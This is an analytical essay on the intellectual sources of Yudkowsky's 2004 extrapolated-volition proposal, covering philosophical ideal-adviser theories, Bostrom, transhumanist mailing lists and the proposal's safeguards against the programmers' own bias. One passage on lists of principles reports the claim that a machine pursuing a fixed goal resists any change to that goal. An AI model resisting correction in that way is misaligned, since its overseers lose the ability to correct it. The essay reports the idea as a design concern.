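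Yudkowsky used the word "upgrades" when Christian Rovner asked him how the extrapolation would work. He answered that, in principle, the AI approximates what would happen if somebody reached into your mind, inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year, and watched what your opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years". Only inserting the knowledge would need unusual technology. A woman of twenty could ordinarily live another fifty years, but a woman of seventy would be 120 by the end, so the AI would have to leave her ageing and death out of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky did not comment on this, and readers who hoped to live indefinitely would have had no reason to object.

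The procedure also has no natural stopping place. Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI extrapolated far enough, it might end up with a Power, or something else too alien for the present person to understand. He wanted such distant selves to have much less influence on what the AI actively does, but the AI reaches them by repeating the kinds of steps that corrected Fred's mistake about the boxes.

### Idealised selves in academic philosophy

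The idea of consulting an improved self predates transhumanism. In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author trace it to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

Several philosophers developed the idea in the late twentieth century. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting them repeatedly and vividly with the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed about his situation and made no errors in reasoning. David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you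 were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), based people's reasons for acting on what fully rational versions of them would want them to do.

Brandt and Railton published their work before the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988, and Lewis published his before the Extropians list opened. None of the three needed a theory of future technology. Yet the improved selves they describe can also be superhuman, since no real person is fully informed or free of errors in reasoning. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish between an idealised person, who might be logically omniscient, and an extrapolated one, who is the person as they would be after certain changes and need not be ideal in any way. Yudkowsky's Fred, who knows one extra fact, is much less enhanced than Railton's perfectly informed reasoner.

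Yudkowsky's proposal differs from these theories mainly because a machine has to carry it out. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains this with a chess program. The programmer cannot just tell the program to make good moves, but has to define them in a way that a computer can calculate or at least approximate. Similarly, a philosopher can stipulate that someone is perfectly informed without saying what sort of brain could hold the information, but Yudkowsky needed a procedure that an AI could approximate. This may be why his definition mentions neurons and computing power and Lewis's does not. If so, engineering requirements would have led to some of the enhancement in the proposal even without transhumanist influence.

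Yudkowsky also extended the idea from one person's good to a decision by everybody. Smith thought fully rational people would converge on the same desires, whereas Yudkowsky would have the AI look for convergence and accepted that it might find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent.

The academic theories define what value is, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, Yudkowsky's procedure is only a way of finding out what people value, and it can make some mistakes and still lead to a good outcome. An objection that would refute a definition may therefore not refute the procedure. But the procedure's mistakes could harm Fred because an AI would act on them, while a philosopher who is wrong about Fred's good does him no harm.

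Yudkowsky's third improvement addresses an objection that philosophers had already raised. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the judgements of our fully informed selves may have no authority over us. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) reports her complaint that theories based on such judgements identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu's solution was to count the ideals as part of her motivation. Yudkowsky's AI does something similar when it lets Fred's ideal of a life without hatred override his hatred of Steve.

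Yudkowsky mentioned none of these philosophers in his 2004 text. He again credited Egan's *Diaspora*, joking that we should blame Egan for the next billion years. Years later, Muehlhauser and a co-author recommended "ideal preference theories" as a promising approach to machine ethics. So people close to the Institute connected its work with academic philosophy, but the only evidence that Yudkowsky took the idea from academic philosophy is the resemblance between them.

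### Bostrom's use of Lewis

In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) applied Lewis's theory to posthuman life. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand what it is like to be human, and Bostrom suggested that we may be just as unable to understand what it would be like to be posthuman. On Lewis's theory, something can be a value for you even if you don't want it and can't yet imagine it, as long as you would want to want it if you knew it perfectly. Bostrom concluded that parts of posthuman life may already be among our values, and that exploring them would not mean giving up the values we have.

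The same passage appears, almost word for word, in a better-known essay, Bostrom (2003), *Transhumanist Values*. Two copies on Bostrom's website give different publication years for the volume containing the essay, 2003 and 2005. The publisher's record of Bostrom's genetics article gives 2003, so he had made the argument before May 2004 whichever date is right for the essay.

Yudkowsky could have read it, since he and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians list. He also used a phrase like Lewis's when he wrote that we may want things we "wouldn't want to want if we knew more, thought faster". But philosophers had for decades been discussing what people want to want, and Yudkowsky cited neither Lewis nor Bostrom. He and Bostrom may have reached similar ideas separately.

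Bostrom's argument shows only that posthuman life may contain things we would value. Someone who knew posthuman life perfectly might want nothing to do with it, and she might also treasure something in ordinary life that an enhanced person could no longer appreciate. Bostrom carefully wrote that some posthuman values "may well be" ours, but he also called technological enhancement "a means that we ought to pursue". Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, examines the argument that we should become posthuman because it would be better for us. He regards Bostrom as its most articulate defender, but finds the argument deficient on several "lethal counts".

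### Taking advice from an improved self or becoming like her

Bostrom used improved judgement to support changing people, which Yudkowsky's procedure doesn't require. Someone who could consult a better version of herself might take that version's advice or try to become like her, and the two can lead to quite different actions. crazy88 and the co-author imagine a woman who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, so if the woman copied her, she would miss the film. The woman should instead do what the informed version would advise for someone who doesn't know the time.

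Smith illustrated the same distinction with a squash player who has just lost badly. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that he would hit his opponent with his racket if he got close, so the rational version would advise him to leave.

Yudkowsky's procedure needs only the extrapolated self's advice. The AI works out what extrapolated people would decide about the world that actual people live in, and Fred can get box B without changing. Yudkowsky denied any duty to change his own mind to match the result, which he could hardly have done if he had meant the extrapolated self as an example to follow.

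In some passages, however, Yudkowsky treated the extrapolated self as what a person was on course to become. He warned Philip Sutton that someone who argues with her own extrapolated volition is opposing "the place you would have otherwise gone", and said he needed to make his own decisions so that "someday I can grow up and vote". He put off direct voting only until people's decisions roughly agreed with their volitions, so he expected people to close much of the gap between the two eventually. The method didn't depend on this hope, because the AI could still extrapolate people's volitions if they never closed the gap.

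An adviser may still recommend becoming like her. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considered an extrapolated agent whose existence is so perfect that ordinary human life seems worse than death. The commenter thought the agent's obvious advice would be "to uplift the ordinary human to its own level", and that this should always be possible because the AI had already done it to create the adviser. The distinction between advice and example allows this recommendation, though the procedure does not require it.

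### A woman who refuses a memory implant

Suppose a doctor offers a woman a safe memory implant. She refuses because she wrongly believes that it causes dementia. In a second version of the story, she knows it is safe but refuses because she values remembering things by her own effort. The four improvements affect the two refusals differently:

| Improvement to the model | She thinks it causes dementia | She values unaided effort |
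|---|---|---|
| Knew more | It learns that the implant is safe, and her reason disappears | No fact refutes the value, though some beliefs behind it may be false |
| Thought faster | It may find other reasons for or against, but not the old one | It may find inconsistencies and revise or narrow the objection |
| Were more the person she wished she were | It may become less fearful, if she wishes she were | The refusal gets stronger if she is proud of it, and weaker if she thinks it is vanity |
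| Had grown up farther together | It meets people who have used implants for years | It hears other people's arguments, and feels pressure to be like them |

The first refusal fails immediately, like Fred's request for box A. This doesn't mean that her volition is to have the implant, since she may never have had a reason to accept it and may dislike surgery. An AI that treated the lost objection as a request would be inventing a wish for her. She could also be muddled, like the stubborn Fred, if she refuses to look at evidence about dementia but would be furious to learn that she had gone without the implant for nothing.

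The second refusal survives if she would still endorse it after thinking it through. Suppose she keeps a diary. In the model, she has more time to think, and she might notice that the diary also helps her remember and conclude that unaided effort matters less to her than she had supposed. Or she might decide that a diary is different because she has to write it and look things up. Either result would be fair, since it comes from her own standards. The third improvement protects her most, because the person she wishes she were remembers without help.

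The extra neurons are harder to justify in her case. If the AI enlarges the model's memory to help it think, it gives the model what she refused. The enlarged model remembers everything without trying, so it might stop caring about effort because it no longer makes any, without having found a good argument against her view. The AI could avoid this by giving the model more time and leaving its memory unchanged. It would probably lose little by doing so, because an ordinary mind can understand the question of whether to have an implant.

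Growing up together could also pressure her into accepting an implant. If everyone else in the model had one, she might give in because she was tired of being the only person who forgot things. Yudkowsky's provision for leaving out some social influences would help if people agreed that such pressure shouldn't count, but they might regard it as a normal part of growing up.

### Whether an enhanced judge would favour enhancement

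David Sobel published a related objection to ideal-adviser theories in 1994. As crazy88 and the co-author explain it, an ideal adviser who is used to perfection might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead. The adviser would be judging her life against its own rather than by how good it is for her. In the implant case, a judge with a perfect memory might similarly see the woman's forgetfulness as a terrible handicap, though she has never thought of it as one.

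Sobel also argued that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. The fairest procedure he could find was to have the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. To follow this procedure, the AI would have to run the model through one life with the implant and one without. But the model would then recall a life of forgetting things with a memory that holds everything, which may be very different from living that life. Sobel thought the process might also drive the adviser mad.

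crazy88 and the co-author suggest using a parliament of different versions of the person, an idea they take from Bostrom. Each version develops from a different time in her life or along a different path, and they vote and bargain over what she should do. Some of the women in this parliament could have implants while others did not. No single member would have to live every life and forget it, so the problems with amnesia disappear. But someone has to choose the members, and a parliament in which most of them had enlarged memories might well vote for implants. The LessWrong post admits that Sobel's worry about condescending advisers probably still applies.

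Being glad afterwards is not enough to show that a change was good. People who learn to read are nearly always glad they did, which seems like decent evidence in favour of reading, but a heroin addict may also think that heroin is a great idea. The heroin example comes from a commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, almost certainly Yudkowsky, since he calls an addicted version of himself "Eliezer". He wanted an AI to judge future experiences by the values he has now, including his present views about acquiring new desires, and not to count the addict's overpowering desire as a reason to give him heroin. On this rule, the woman's present view of implants would still count even if every version of her with an implant loved it.

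The same commenter answered Sobel with behavioural economics. People usually feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so how they judge a life depends on what they compare it with. This makes their preferences inconsistent, and an AI trying to make them consistent would have to remove the effect anyway. It would then compare the lives themselves, using an accurate model of how the actual woman experiences hers. If that worked, the judge would no longer see her ordinary memory as a huge loss, though it might still prefer the implant for some better reason.

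Yudkowsky's 2004 reply to Samantha Atkins about wisdom also bears on this objection. He insisted that the extrapolation start "from the foothills of your current self", not from a superior being's opinion of the person. It proceeds in steps, with each improved self setting the standard for the next, and the AI keeps track of how far the extrapolation has gone.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that the AI applies a transhumanist ideal to everybody. A woman who admires unaided effort and a man who wants to become a Power would start from different standards, and the procedure doesn't require them to reach the same result. The answer is less convincing against the objection about enhanced judges. The woman approves only the first step, and each later self approves the next, so starting from her standards doesn't guarantee that she would accept where they lead. If one of those steps makes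 her stop caring about effort, her later selves will see nothing wrong with it. Philosophers discuss a similar problem as "transformative choice", in which a decision changes the values by which we later judge it.

She also does not choose the first steps. The programmers decide that the AI should ask what she would think if she knew more and thought faster, and Yudkowsky decided that thinking faster could include more neurons. Arbital concedes that even terms such as "know more" seem "value-laden". The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" in the 2004 text is a partial safeguard. Yudkowsky explained that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and parts of her personality that she would want it to. But "would want" leaves it unclear whether the present woman or an improved version of her decides this. He also applied the rule to what the AI includes from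 her mind, and did not say whether she could refuse additions such as extra neurons.

An AI could answer most of the objection by checking what changed the model's mind. If the model drops her refusal after hearing an argument that she could follow and would accept, the AI has good evidence that the refusal was a mistake. If the model drops it only after receiving a larger memory, the AI should give that result little weight. Yudkowsky's rule of trusting distant selves less has a similar effect, but it depends on how hard a volition is to explain to the present person, not on whether an enhancement caused it.

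For questions like the implant, the AI could probably rely on facts and time, without enhancement even in its model. It's harder to see how that would work for the question that mattered most to Yudkowsky, what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He thought that Fred the hunter-gatherer might have to become smarter before he could answer it, and that the real Fred might not even recognise the smarter one.

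## Posthuman expectations in the 2004 text

The smarter Fred exists only in the AI's model. But the 2004 text also contains expectations about real people and the world they will live in, and a reader who had never seen SL4 would probably notice six of them. Yudkowsky mentions most of them in passing, as if his readers already agreed:

| Expectation | His words | Where he says it |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death are optional | "slowly lose neurons, and die" | suggested rules for a good world |
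| Vast numbers of people will live in space | "stars and galaxies become our cities" | his motives for the proposal |
| A person might develop into a Power | "we may end up with a Power" | rules about how much to trust distant selves |
| People may become uploads | "unless we become uploads" | an answer about simulating people |
| One machine could change almost anything | "could tear apart a god like tinfoil" | an answer about where the AI gets its power |
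| Humanity is still immature | "a breathing space to grow up" | his reply to Samantha Atkins |

We can test how much the proposal depends on an expectation by removing it and seeing what else has to change. If the programmers would have to build a different AI, the expectation is part of the procedure. If only Yudkowsky's suggestions for life afterwards would change, it is part of his picture of a good world, the Nice Place to Live. Some expectations could be removed without affecting either. The tone of a remark is a poor guide to how much the proposal depends on it, since the line about tinfoil is a joke but the procedure can't work without the power it describes.

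### Uploads

Yudkowsky mentions uploads while explaining why no AI could predict people perfectly. Quantum events would make any prediction diverge from the real person, unless that person were an upload running on hardware isolated from the outside world. Removing this exception would simplify his point without changing the AI he proposes, because that AI needs only approximate predictions.

Uploading also appears in his list of things about the future that might shock us, near an attack by tentacle monsters. Members of the SL4 mailing list were used to this sort of humour. *HUMOR*, a table of comic AI disasters posted there in October 2003, includes an AI that spreads a bizarre subculture, such as hentai anime (pornographic Japanese animation), across all of human space. The proposal doesn't depend on either of these mentions of uploading, one of which is an illustration and the other a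 provocation.

In 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had grown up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book by the science writer Ed Regis. He had wanted to walk through his favourite fictional worlds as an upload, build his own planet and explore the galaxy with "effective immortality", but he said he had since lost those dreams. Because he named the book himself, this is close to the strongest kind of evidence for where his interest in uploading came from, although it supports the book as a source at least as much as the mailing list.

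Yudkowsky still expected uploading or something like it. In a message that a list member called Wolfkin quoted in late 1998, he predicted that by 2050 at the latest, barring a war that destroyed civilization, there would be nothing "recognizably mortal, much less human" in the Solar System. Another member doubted that everyone would want to upload. Wolfkin agreed that most people probably never would, but thought that even a few minds running ten times faster could take the Earth's resources from everyone else, so the choice was "upload or else". The 2004 text contains no such forecast and no date.

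The procedure also assumes that a machine can model a human mind well enough to predict its decisions, and this related assumption is much harder to remove. Anyone who expects to be uploaded, or who wants an AI to extrapolate volitions, must believe something like this. Transhumanists favour this view of the mind, but Yudkowsky intended the procedure to do no harm if it was wrong. If human moral judgement depended on something no computer could reproduce, he wrote, the AI would find that it couldn't predict people, and the attempt would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". The same would happen if people turned out not to want predictions from a machine without an immortal soul.

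### Ageing and the stars

Yudkowsky gave ageing as an example of a "background rule", a regularity that people experience as a law of nature. He suggested that extrapolated humanity should choose a few such rules instead of managing everyone's life in detail. He described the present rule, that we weaken and die, as "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer".

*A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009) is the Extropian counterpart, which More first read at an Extropian conference in 1999. He thanked nature for her work, complained that she makes us die "just as we're beginning to attain wisdom", and announced seven amendments to the human constitution. The first would end "the tyranny of aging and death". More and Yudkowsky both treat ageing as a provision that somebody can rewrite, a more specific similarity than a shared dislike of dying. But More wanted people to decide individually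 how long to live, whereas a background rule would apply to everyone. He was revising the letter when he posted it in 2009, so some of the wording may be later than Yudkowsky's essay.

There is better evidence of continuity. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he had never heard a good argument for death that wasn't a fairy tale, though he wanted a Friendly AI to be ready in case there was one. He and Bostrom could each have reached this view independently. Bostrom begins his history of the wish for immortality with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who found a herb of immortality at the bottom of the sea and lost it to a snake.

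The remark about ageing is only an example in Yudkowsky's description of a good world, and he could have used gravity instead. He kept all such rules out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses. If extrapolated humanity wanted to go on ageing, the AI would have no instruction to prevent it.

Yudkowsky wrote of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" in the future. An octillion is 10<sup>27</sup>, or more than a hundred million billion future lives for each person alive in 2004. Boundless expansion was an Extropian principle, but science fiction explains his expectation of it at least as well, because in his 1998 message he quoted Vernor Vinge's recollection of having wanted "interstellar empires" and contrasted Vinge's 1950s childhood with his own. The expectation evidently seemed natural to him, since even the al-Qaeda programmers in one of his thought experiments hope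 that Islam will spread "across stars and galaxies".

Yudkowsky used the octillions of future people as part of his argument for caution, because a mistake would do more harm if more people had to live with it. Someone who expects ten billion people to stay on Earth has a weaker form of the same reason to be careful. The AI would be the same in either case, since it starts from the people alive at the time and gives future generations no vote. Yudkowsky also thought the six billion people alive in 2004 mattered more than a simple count suggested, because they "carry the seed complexity" from which the rest would grow.

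### One very powerful machine

The superintelligence itself cannot be removed from the proposal, because the proposal is about what it should do. If the AI were much weaker, extrapolating humanity's volition would produce something like an opinion poll, which anyone could ignore. If there were many AIs of similar strength, humanity's decision would have to compete with the other AIs' goals.

The idea that greater intelligence would bring this much power was widespread. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected it to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. But many Extropians didn't expect one machine to hold the power. Hanson, for example, imagined a market of many competing uploads. The single machine comes from Yudkowsky's own Sysop, so the evidence here points to continuity with his earlier work rather than Extropian influence.

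In March 2001 a list member, Jim Fehlinger, asked what would happen if the Sysop went "a little dotty" or its clients unanimously decided to leave it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would drop the arrangement if it failed, since the Sysop was only his prediction and "not intrinsic to Friendliness". He made a similar distinction in 2004, when he made a powerful AI part of the procedure but let humanity decide whether to keep living under one.

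The procedure may need a less powerful AI than the jokes suggest. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from the AI and would prefer to do the rest themselves. An AI that couldn't abolish old age could still give that help, perhaps by stopping someone from building a more dangerous AI.

### Powers and growing up

Yudkowsky acknowledged his debt to Vinge, whose word "Power" he had adopted. He told the Extropians in 1998 that one sentence in Vinge's *True Names* had shown him how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) had announced an essay meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". In the *Singularitarian Principles*, he asked whether the "domino chain of enhancement" would stop at "superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond". The 2004 extrapolation is open-ended in the same way, reflecting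 both his well-documented debt to Vinge and continuity with his own earlier writing.

Yudkowsky drew the boundary of humanity at Powers, not at enhancement in general. In 1999 he counted genetically engineered geniuses and people with extra neurons as "us", because their basic style of thinking would be much the same. By that standard, a person with the extra neurons he allowed under "thought faster" would still count as human.

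Yudkowsky used cheesecake to illustrate that the AI should give a Power's warnings much more weight than its recommendations. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

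Without the Powers, the programmers would have to limit the extrapolation, perhaps to conclusions that people could accept after a long education. The procedure would lose mainly its warnings and otherwise change little, because Yudkowsky already expected these medium-distance volitions to guide most of the positive actions. He also said he would want "a comprehensible reason" before handing the world to an incomprehensible volition.

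However, his late correction to the essay complicates this. He moved the limits on Powers, along with other rules, to the Nice Place to Live, but left the open-ended extrapolation in the procedure. As the text stands, the procedure could produce a Power, but the limits on it are optional. He probably didn't intend this, since he didn't discuss Powers when he made the change.

The expectation that humanity will grow up appears in both the extrapolation procedure and his description of life under the AI. The breathing space he offered Atkins belongs to the description. But "had grown up farther together" is one of the procedure's four improvements, and without it the AI would be much less able to anticipate moral progress, because people who only learned more facts on their own might never see what was wrong with their normal practices.

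Max More also compared humanity to a child growing up when he told Mother Nature that "we have reached our childhood's end". More thought humanity was old enough to leave home and rebuild itself, while Yudkowsky thought it still needed time. The comparison is too common to show that Yudkowsky borrowed it from More, and Yudkowsky had himself written in 1998 of people living in a simulated world until they grew up.

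Growing up, in the 2004 text, doesn't have to mean becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky's condition for direct voting was that people "know enough, are smart enough, experienced enough, wise enough". Ordinary people can become more knowledgeable, experienced and wise without technology. Only "smart enough" hints at enhancement, and he didn't say how smart.

### "Human" and "humane"

Yudkowsky distinguished "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is "that which, being human, we wish we were". He wanted the AI to extrapolate people's aspiration to be humane as well as their humanity. The word "humane" was already in use around him. The 2003 joke table includes an AI that has absorbed "the humane sense of humor" and become an incorrigible practical joker, and in the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson called the Institute a community for "humane AI research".

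This distinction is weaker evidence against a posthuman ideal than it may seem. Yudkowsky described our distant future selves as "unimaginably alien, powerful, and humane", so a being can be humane without being recognizably human. He also agreed with More that current human nature is not the final standard. But More went on to say that we can become posthuman, free from disease, ageing and inevitable death, whereas Yudkowsky used "humane" for whatever people wish they were, without specifying what that would be.

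His list of what he valued in humanity is better evidence because it is so ordinary. It includes love, laughter, sexuality, fairness, moral argument and "juvenile mischief". In 1998 he had scorned people who hoped to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, a 2002 essay on his website, he considered whether transhumans would need artificial danger to have fun and whether they would have to alter themselves to avoid being bored by eternal life. By 2004 he was treating fun as something people already had and an AI might destroy.

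Yudkowsky had also become more cautious. In 1996 his interim meaning of life was to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". In 2004 his one piece of advice for humanity after the Singularity was "Take it sloooow", and he said he was now more careful with his "Humanity points". This seems to refer to role-playing games in which characters lose humanity as they add machine parts to their bodies. The two views are compatible, since someone can hurry to the Singularity and slow down afterwards, but someone who saw human nature only as an obstacle would have no reason to slow down.

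Yudkowsky listed seven motives for the proposal:

- to defend humans, their future and humane nature
- to allow for moral growth
- to spare humanity from regretting the programmers' choices forever
- to avoid hijacking its destiny
- to give people no reason to fight over the AI
- to keep humanity in charge of itself
- to help people

Becoming posthuman is not among them, although Yudkowsky had made Apotheosis a principle a few years earlier and Goertzel had made growth a goal that February. The words "transhuman" and "posthuman" don't appear in the essay. In 2001 Yudkowsky had insisted on reserving "posthuman" for genuine posthuman entities, but that restriction can't explain the word's absence, since a Power would certainly qualify.

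Yudkowsky more likely left posthumanity off the list because he thought the choice belonged to humanity than because he wanted to hide his hopes from newcomers. A reader might suspect concealment because Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice about his ranking of audiences, recommends careful wording as a way of moving people up the scale and suggests making the most extreme ideas friendlier to "newbies". But a writer trying not to alarm newcomers would hardly have mentioned octillions of lives, torn-up gods and tentacle monsters.

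He probably still expected people to choose it. When he imagined how the America of 2000 would horrify someone from 1800, he added that this was "not much of a gap", because "everyone, then and now, was human".

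## How the text tries to keep its author's values out of the result

Yudkowsky probably expected people to become posthuman, but he didn't want the AI to bring this about merely because its designer expected it. The 2004 text therefore restricts what the programmers may write into the AI and what they may do after seeing its answer. He also tried to stop people on SL4 from arguing about what the answer would be. These precautions would keep out most of what programmers might add deliberately, but they do less to keep out assumptions that programmers don't notice or that seem to them like good sense.

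### Equal votes

Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. A programmer who wanted everyone to live forever would count as one person among six billion.

Yudkowsky expected people to object on behalf of someone like Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. He asked these objectors what general policy they wanted him to follow, and warned that he would delete their names from any advice before reading it. Once the names are deleted, even a selfish adviser does best to say that nobody should get the world. This rules out Dennis's claim, but not a request that the AI obey the true religion, which contains no name to delete.

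He took a similar approach to chance. If the result depended on the random number that starts the program, he would roll thirteen six-sided dice to choose that number and then auction the dice on eBay. He had apparently calculated how many dice he needed. His sample numbers have eight hexadecimal digits, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities. Twelve dice can fall in only 2.2 billion ways, too few to cover them all, while thirteen can fall in about 13 billion.

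### The al-Qaeda thought experiment

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be no worse than filling it with smiley faces. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers, who were more likely to build an AI first. Hibbard, who found this part of the essay confused, took it to mean that good and evil designers are equally likely to produce a dangerous AI, so politics doesn't matter. Hibbard's reading fits the first answer, but Yudkowsky then imagined terrorists who could succeed.

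In the text's example, a group of programmers can solve the technical problems of Friendly AI but have al-Qaeda's morals. They would destroy Israel and the United States and subordinate women to men. But they know they are not wise, and they fear that future Muslim scholars will be horrified by their AI. One of them asks what advice would keep even an atheist American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were writing a superintelligence. He concludes that the programmers should follow that advice themselves, since they are sinners too.

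A colleague suggests telling the man to study the Qur'an and do what it says. Others reply that he would never take this advice and might misread the book if he did. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from a deep error that he doesn't know he is making. He would have a reason to accept the advice if he would also want them to follow it. Someone protests that such a man would only write an AI to crush Islam. The answer is that they must imagine an exceptionally cautious and rational man, because an AI written by any other would fill the solar system with American music videos.

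Yudkowsky, in turn, asks what he would tell the terrorists, and follows that advice himself. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who had gone through the four improvements, rather than trust his present self. They can't tell him to include only Muslims, so they would have him include the whole world. Since only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate quite far, to conclusions that people would accept only after long education and argument. By then, they expect everyone to have seen the truth of Islam. Neither side knows what to do about conclusions too distant for anyone now alive to understand, so both leave that question to the less distant volitions.

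Both sides build the same AI while expecting opposite results, so they have no reason to fight over it. In 1997 Yudkowsky thought humans cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma only by pretending that their choices depend on each other. By 2004 he believed that "a determined altruist" could always find a way to cooperate.

The agreement is fragile because it depends on neither side knowing the result. Yudkowsky advised the terrorists not to check whether humanity ended up Muslim, in case they found a world of atheists and were tempted to meddle. By the same rule, a transhumanist programmer shouldn't check whether humanity ends up posthuman. Yudkowsky also made the agreement easier to reach by inventing terrorists who, like him, had studied evolutionary psychology and Bayesian decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), so it isn't very surprising that they would give the same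 advice he does.

### A traditionalist who rejects faster thinking

A woman might instead believe that God has revealed how people should live, and that they come to understand it through prayer, obedience and tradition. She might think cleverness doesn't help and often leads people astray. What would she tell a programmer whose values she abhorred?

She would like to tell him to obey God's law, but he would never accept that. She might settle for telling him to learn the facts, be humble and try to become a better man, which covers much of Yudkowsky's list. She would accept knowing more, since she thinks God's existence is one of the facts. She wishes she were holier, so she could accept being more the person she wished she were. She might also accept growing up together, though she would worry about who the others were. But she wouldn't advise anyone to think faster as a way of finding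 moral truth, or take that advice herself.

Like "study the Qur'an", "thought faster" fails because one of the parties would never agree to it. The thought experiment can justify this improvement only among people who already trust intelligence to improve moral judgement. This matters for the movement's influence because "thought faster" is the only improvement that Yudkowsky defined to include enhancement.

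Yudkowsky's partial answer was that if the Pnakotic Manuscripts, imaginary ancient texts from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, are "truly the source of all goodness and light", the procedure already covers them. An argument that would convince every open-minded person ought to convince the extrapolated ones. This should reassure a believer who thinks that reason leads to faith, as the terrorists in his example apparently do. It won't reassure the woman if she thinks faith is a gift from God, which a computer model of her might never receive. Yudkowsky said he could only lift his hands helplessly to anyone who wanted one particular morality to be the whole of the law, because he had no time to hear out one argument among a million. The woman could give the same reason for not hearing out his argument for thinking faster.

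She might also simply advise the programmer not to build a superintelligence. This advice is much simpler, doesn't name anyone or favour a religion, and she would willingly follow it herself. It never comes up among the al-Qaeda programmers because they, and the man they imagine, are already building one.

### No list of principles or rights

Yudkowsky complained that everybody else who thought about AI morality had a plan for "Four Great Moral Principles" but hadn't planned for the possibility that they had chosen the wrong four. Such a mistake could be permanent, because a machine that pursues a fixed goal will resist any change to it. If the goal were changed, the machine would achieve less of its present goal.

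He used a formula to explain how much a list would leave out. Suppose we could express everything people care about as a sum:

*U*(*x*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *U*<sub>245</sub>(*x*)

Each term stands for one human drive, and the number 245 is illustrative. Programmers who write ten commandments give the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms, some of them inaccurate, and leave out the other 235. If one of the missing drives is our love of liberty, the AI might protect us from harm by locking us up. Yudkowsky added that human minds don't really run on such functions, so even a complete list would describe them poorly.

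This argument rules out all commandments, including transhumanist ones. Yudkowsky could have instructed the AI to pursue Apotheosis, his earlier principle of endless growth for everyone, but he did not.

Yudkowsky also refused to include a Bill of Rights, though it would have eased Rovner's worry about coercion. He thought that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the procedure's successor would contain one, and that people would then say he should never have put those rights to a vote. He accepted this.

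Leaving rights out could allow torture. Yudkowsky imagined that 80 per cent of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since this would harm nobody who had a vote. In 2001 he had defended the Sysop partly because it would prevent such torture. In 2004 he called the selfish majority "a real possibility" but still would not write a rule against the torture. This is good evidence that he meant the restriction seriously, because it meant giving up a protection he had cared about for years.

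Yudkowsky eventually separated the initial dynamic from the Nice Place to Live, which kept his ideas about a good world out of the AI. Those ideas were guesses, would make the program more complicated, and might be hard to remove later. A decent procedure should also be able to work out rules for a good world without his help.

Yudkowsky could not keep out the assumptions the procedure needs to start. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he wrote, because the AI needs a working definition of volition before it can get a better one from humanity. Humanity can replace the first definition, but only through a decision that the AI has worked out using that definition. He hoped that all reasonable starting points would lead to the same result, but admitted that they might not.

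### Three tries and a Last Judge

If the programmers hated the predicted outcome, Yudkowsky allowed them to turn the AI off, but not to adjust it while it was running. They could then try another procedure, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilization of only exceptionally nice people. He thought they should have "at least three tries", but that anyone who needed more than three was incompetent, so three was the practical limit.

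Yudkowsky equated three tries to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *k* such answers can single out one of 2<sup>*k*</sup> options. To find how many bits it takes to choose among three options, we solve 2<sup>*k*</sup> = 3:

*k* = log<sub>2</sub> 3 = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.0986 / 0.6931 ≈ 1.585

Sixteen tries, Yudkowsky's example of far too many, would come to exactly four bits. His figure for three procedures is slightly low under his own rules, because the programmers can also reject all three and give up, which makes four possible results, or two bits.

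Bits measure how many options someone has, not how much the options differ. A choice between a future with ageing and one without it is a single bit. The calculation also doesn't account for who drew up the options. A team designing three procedures makes thousands of decisions that don't count towards the 1.6 bits. One of Yudkowsky's fallbacks requires somebody to decide who is nice.

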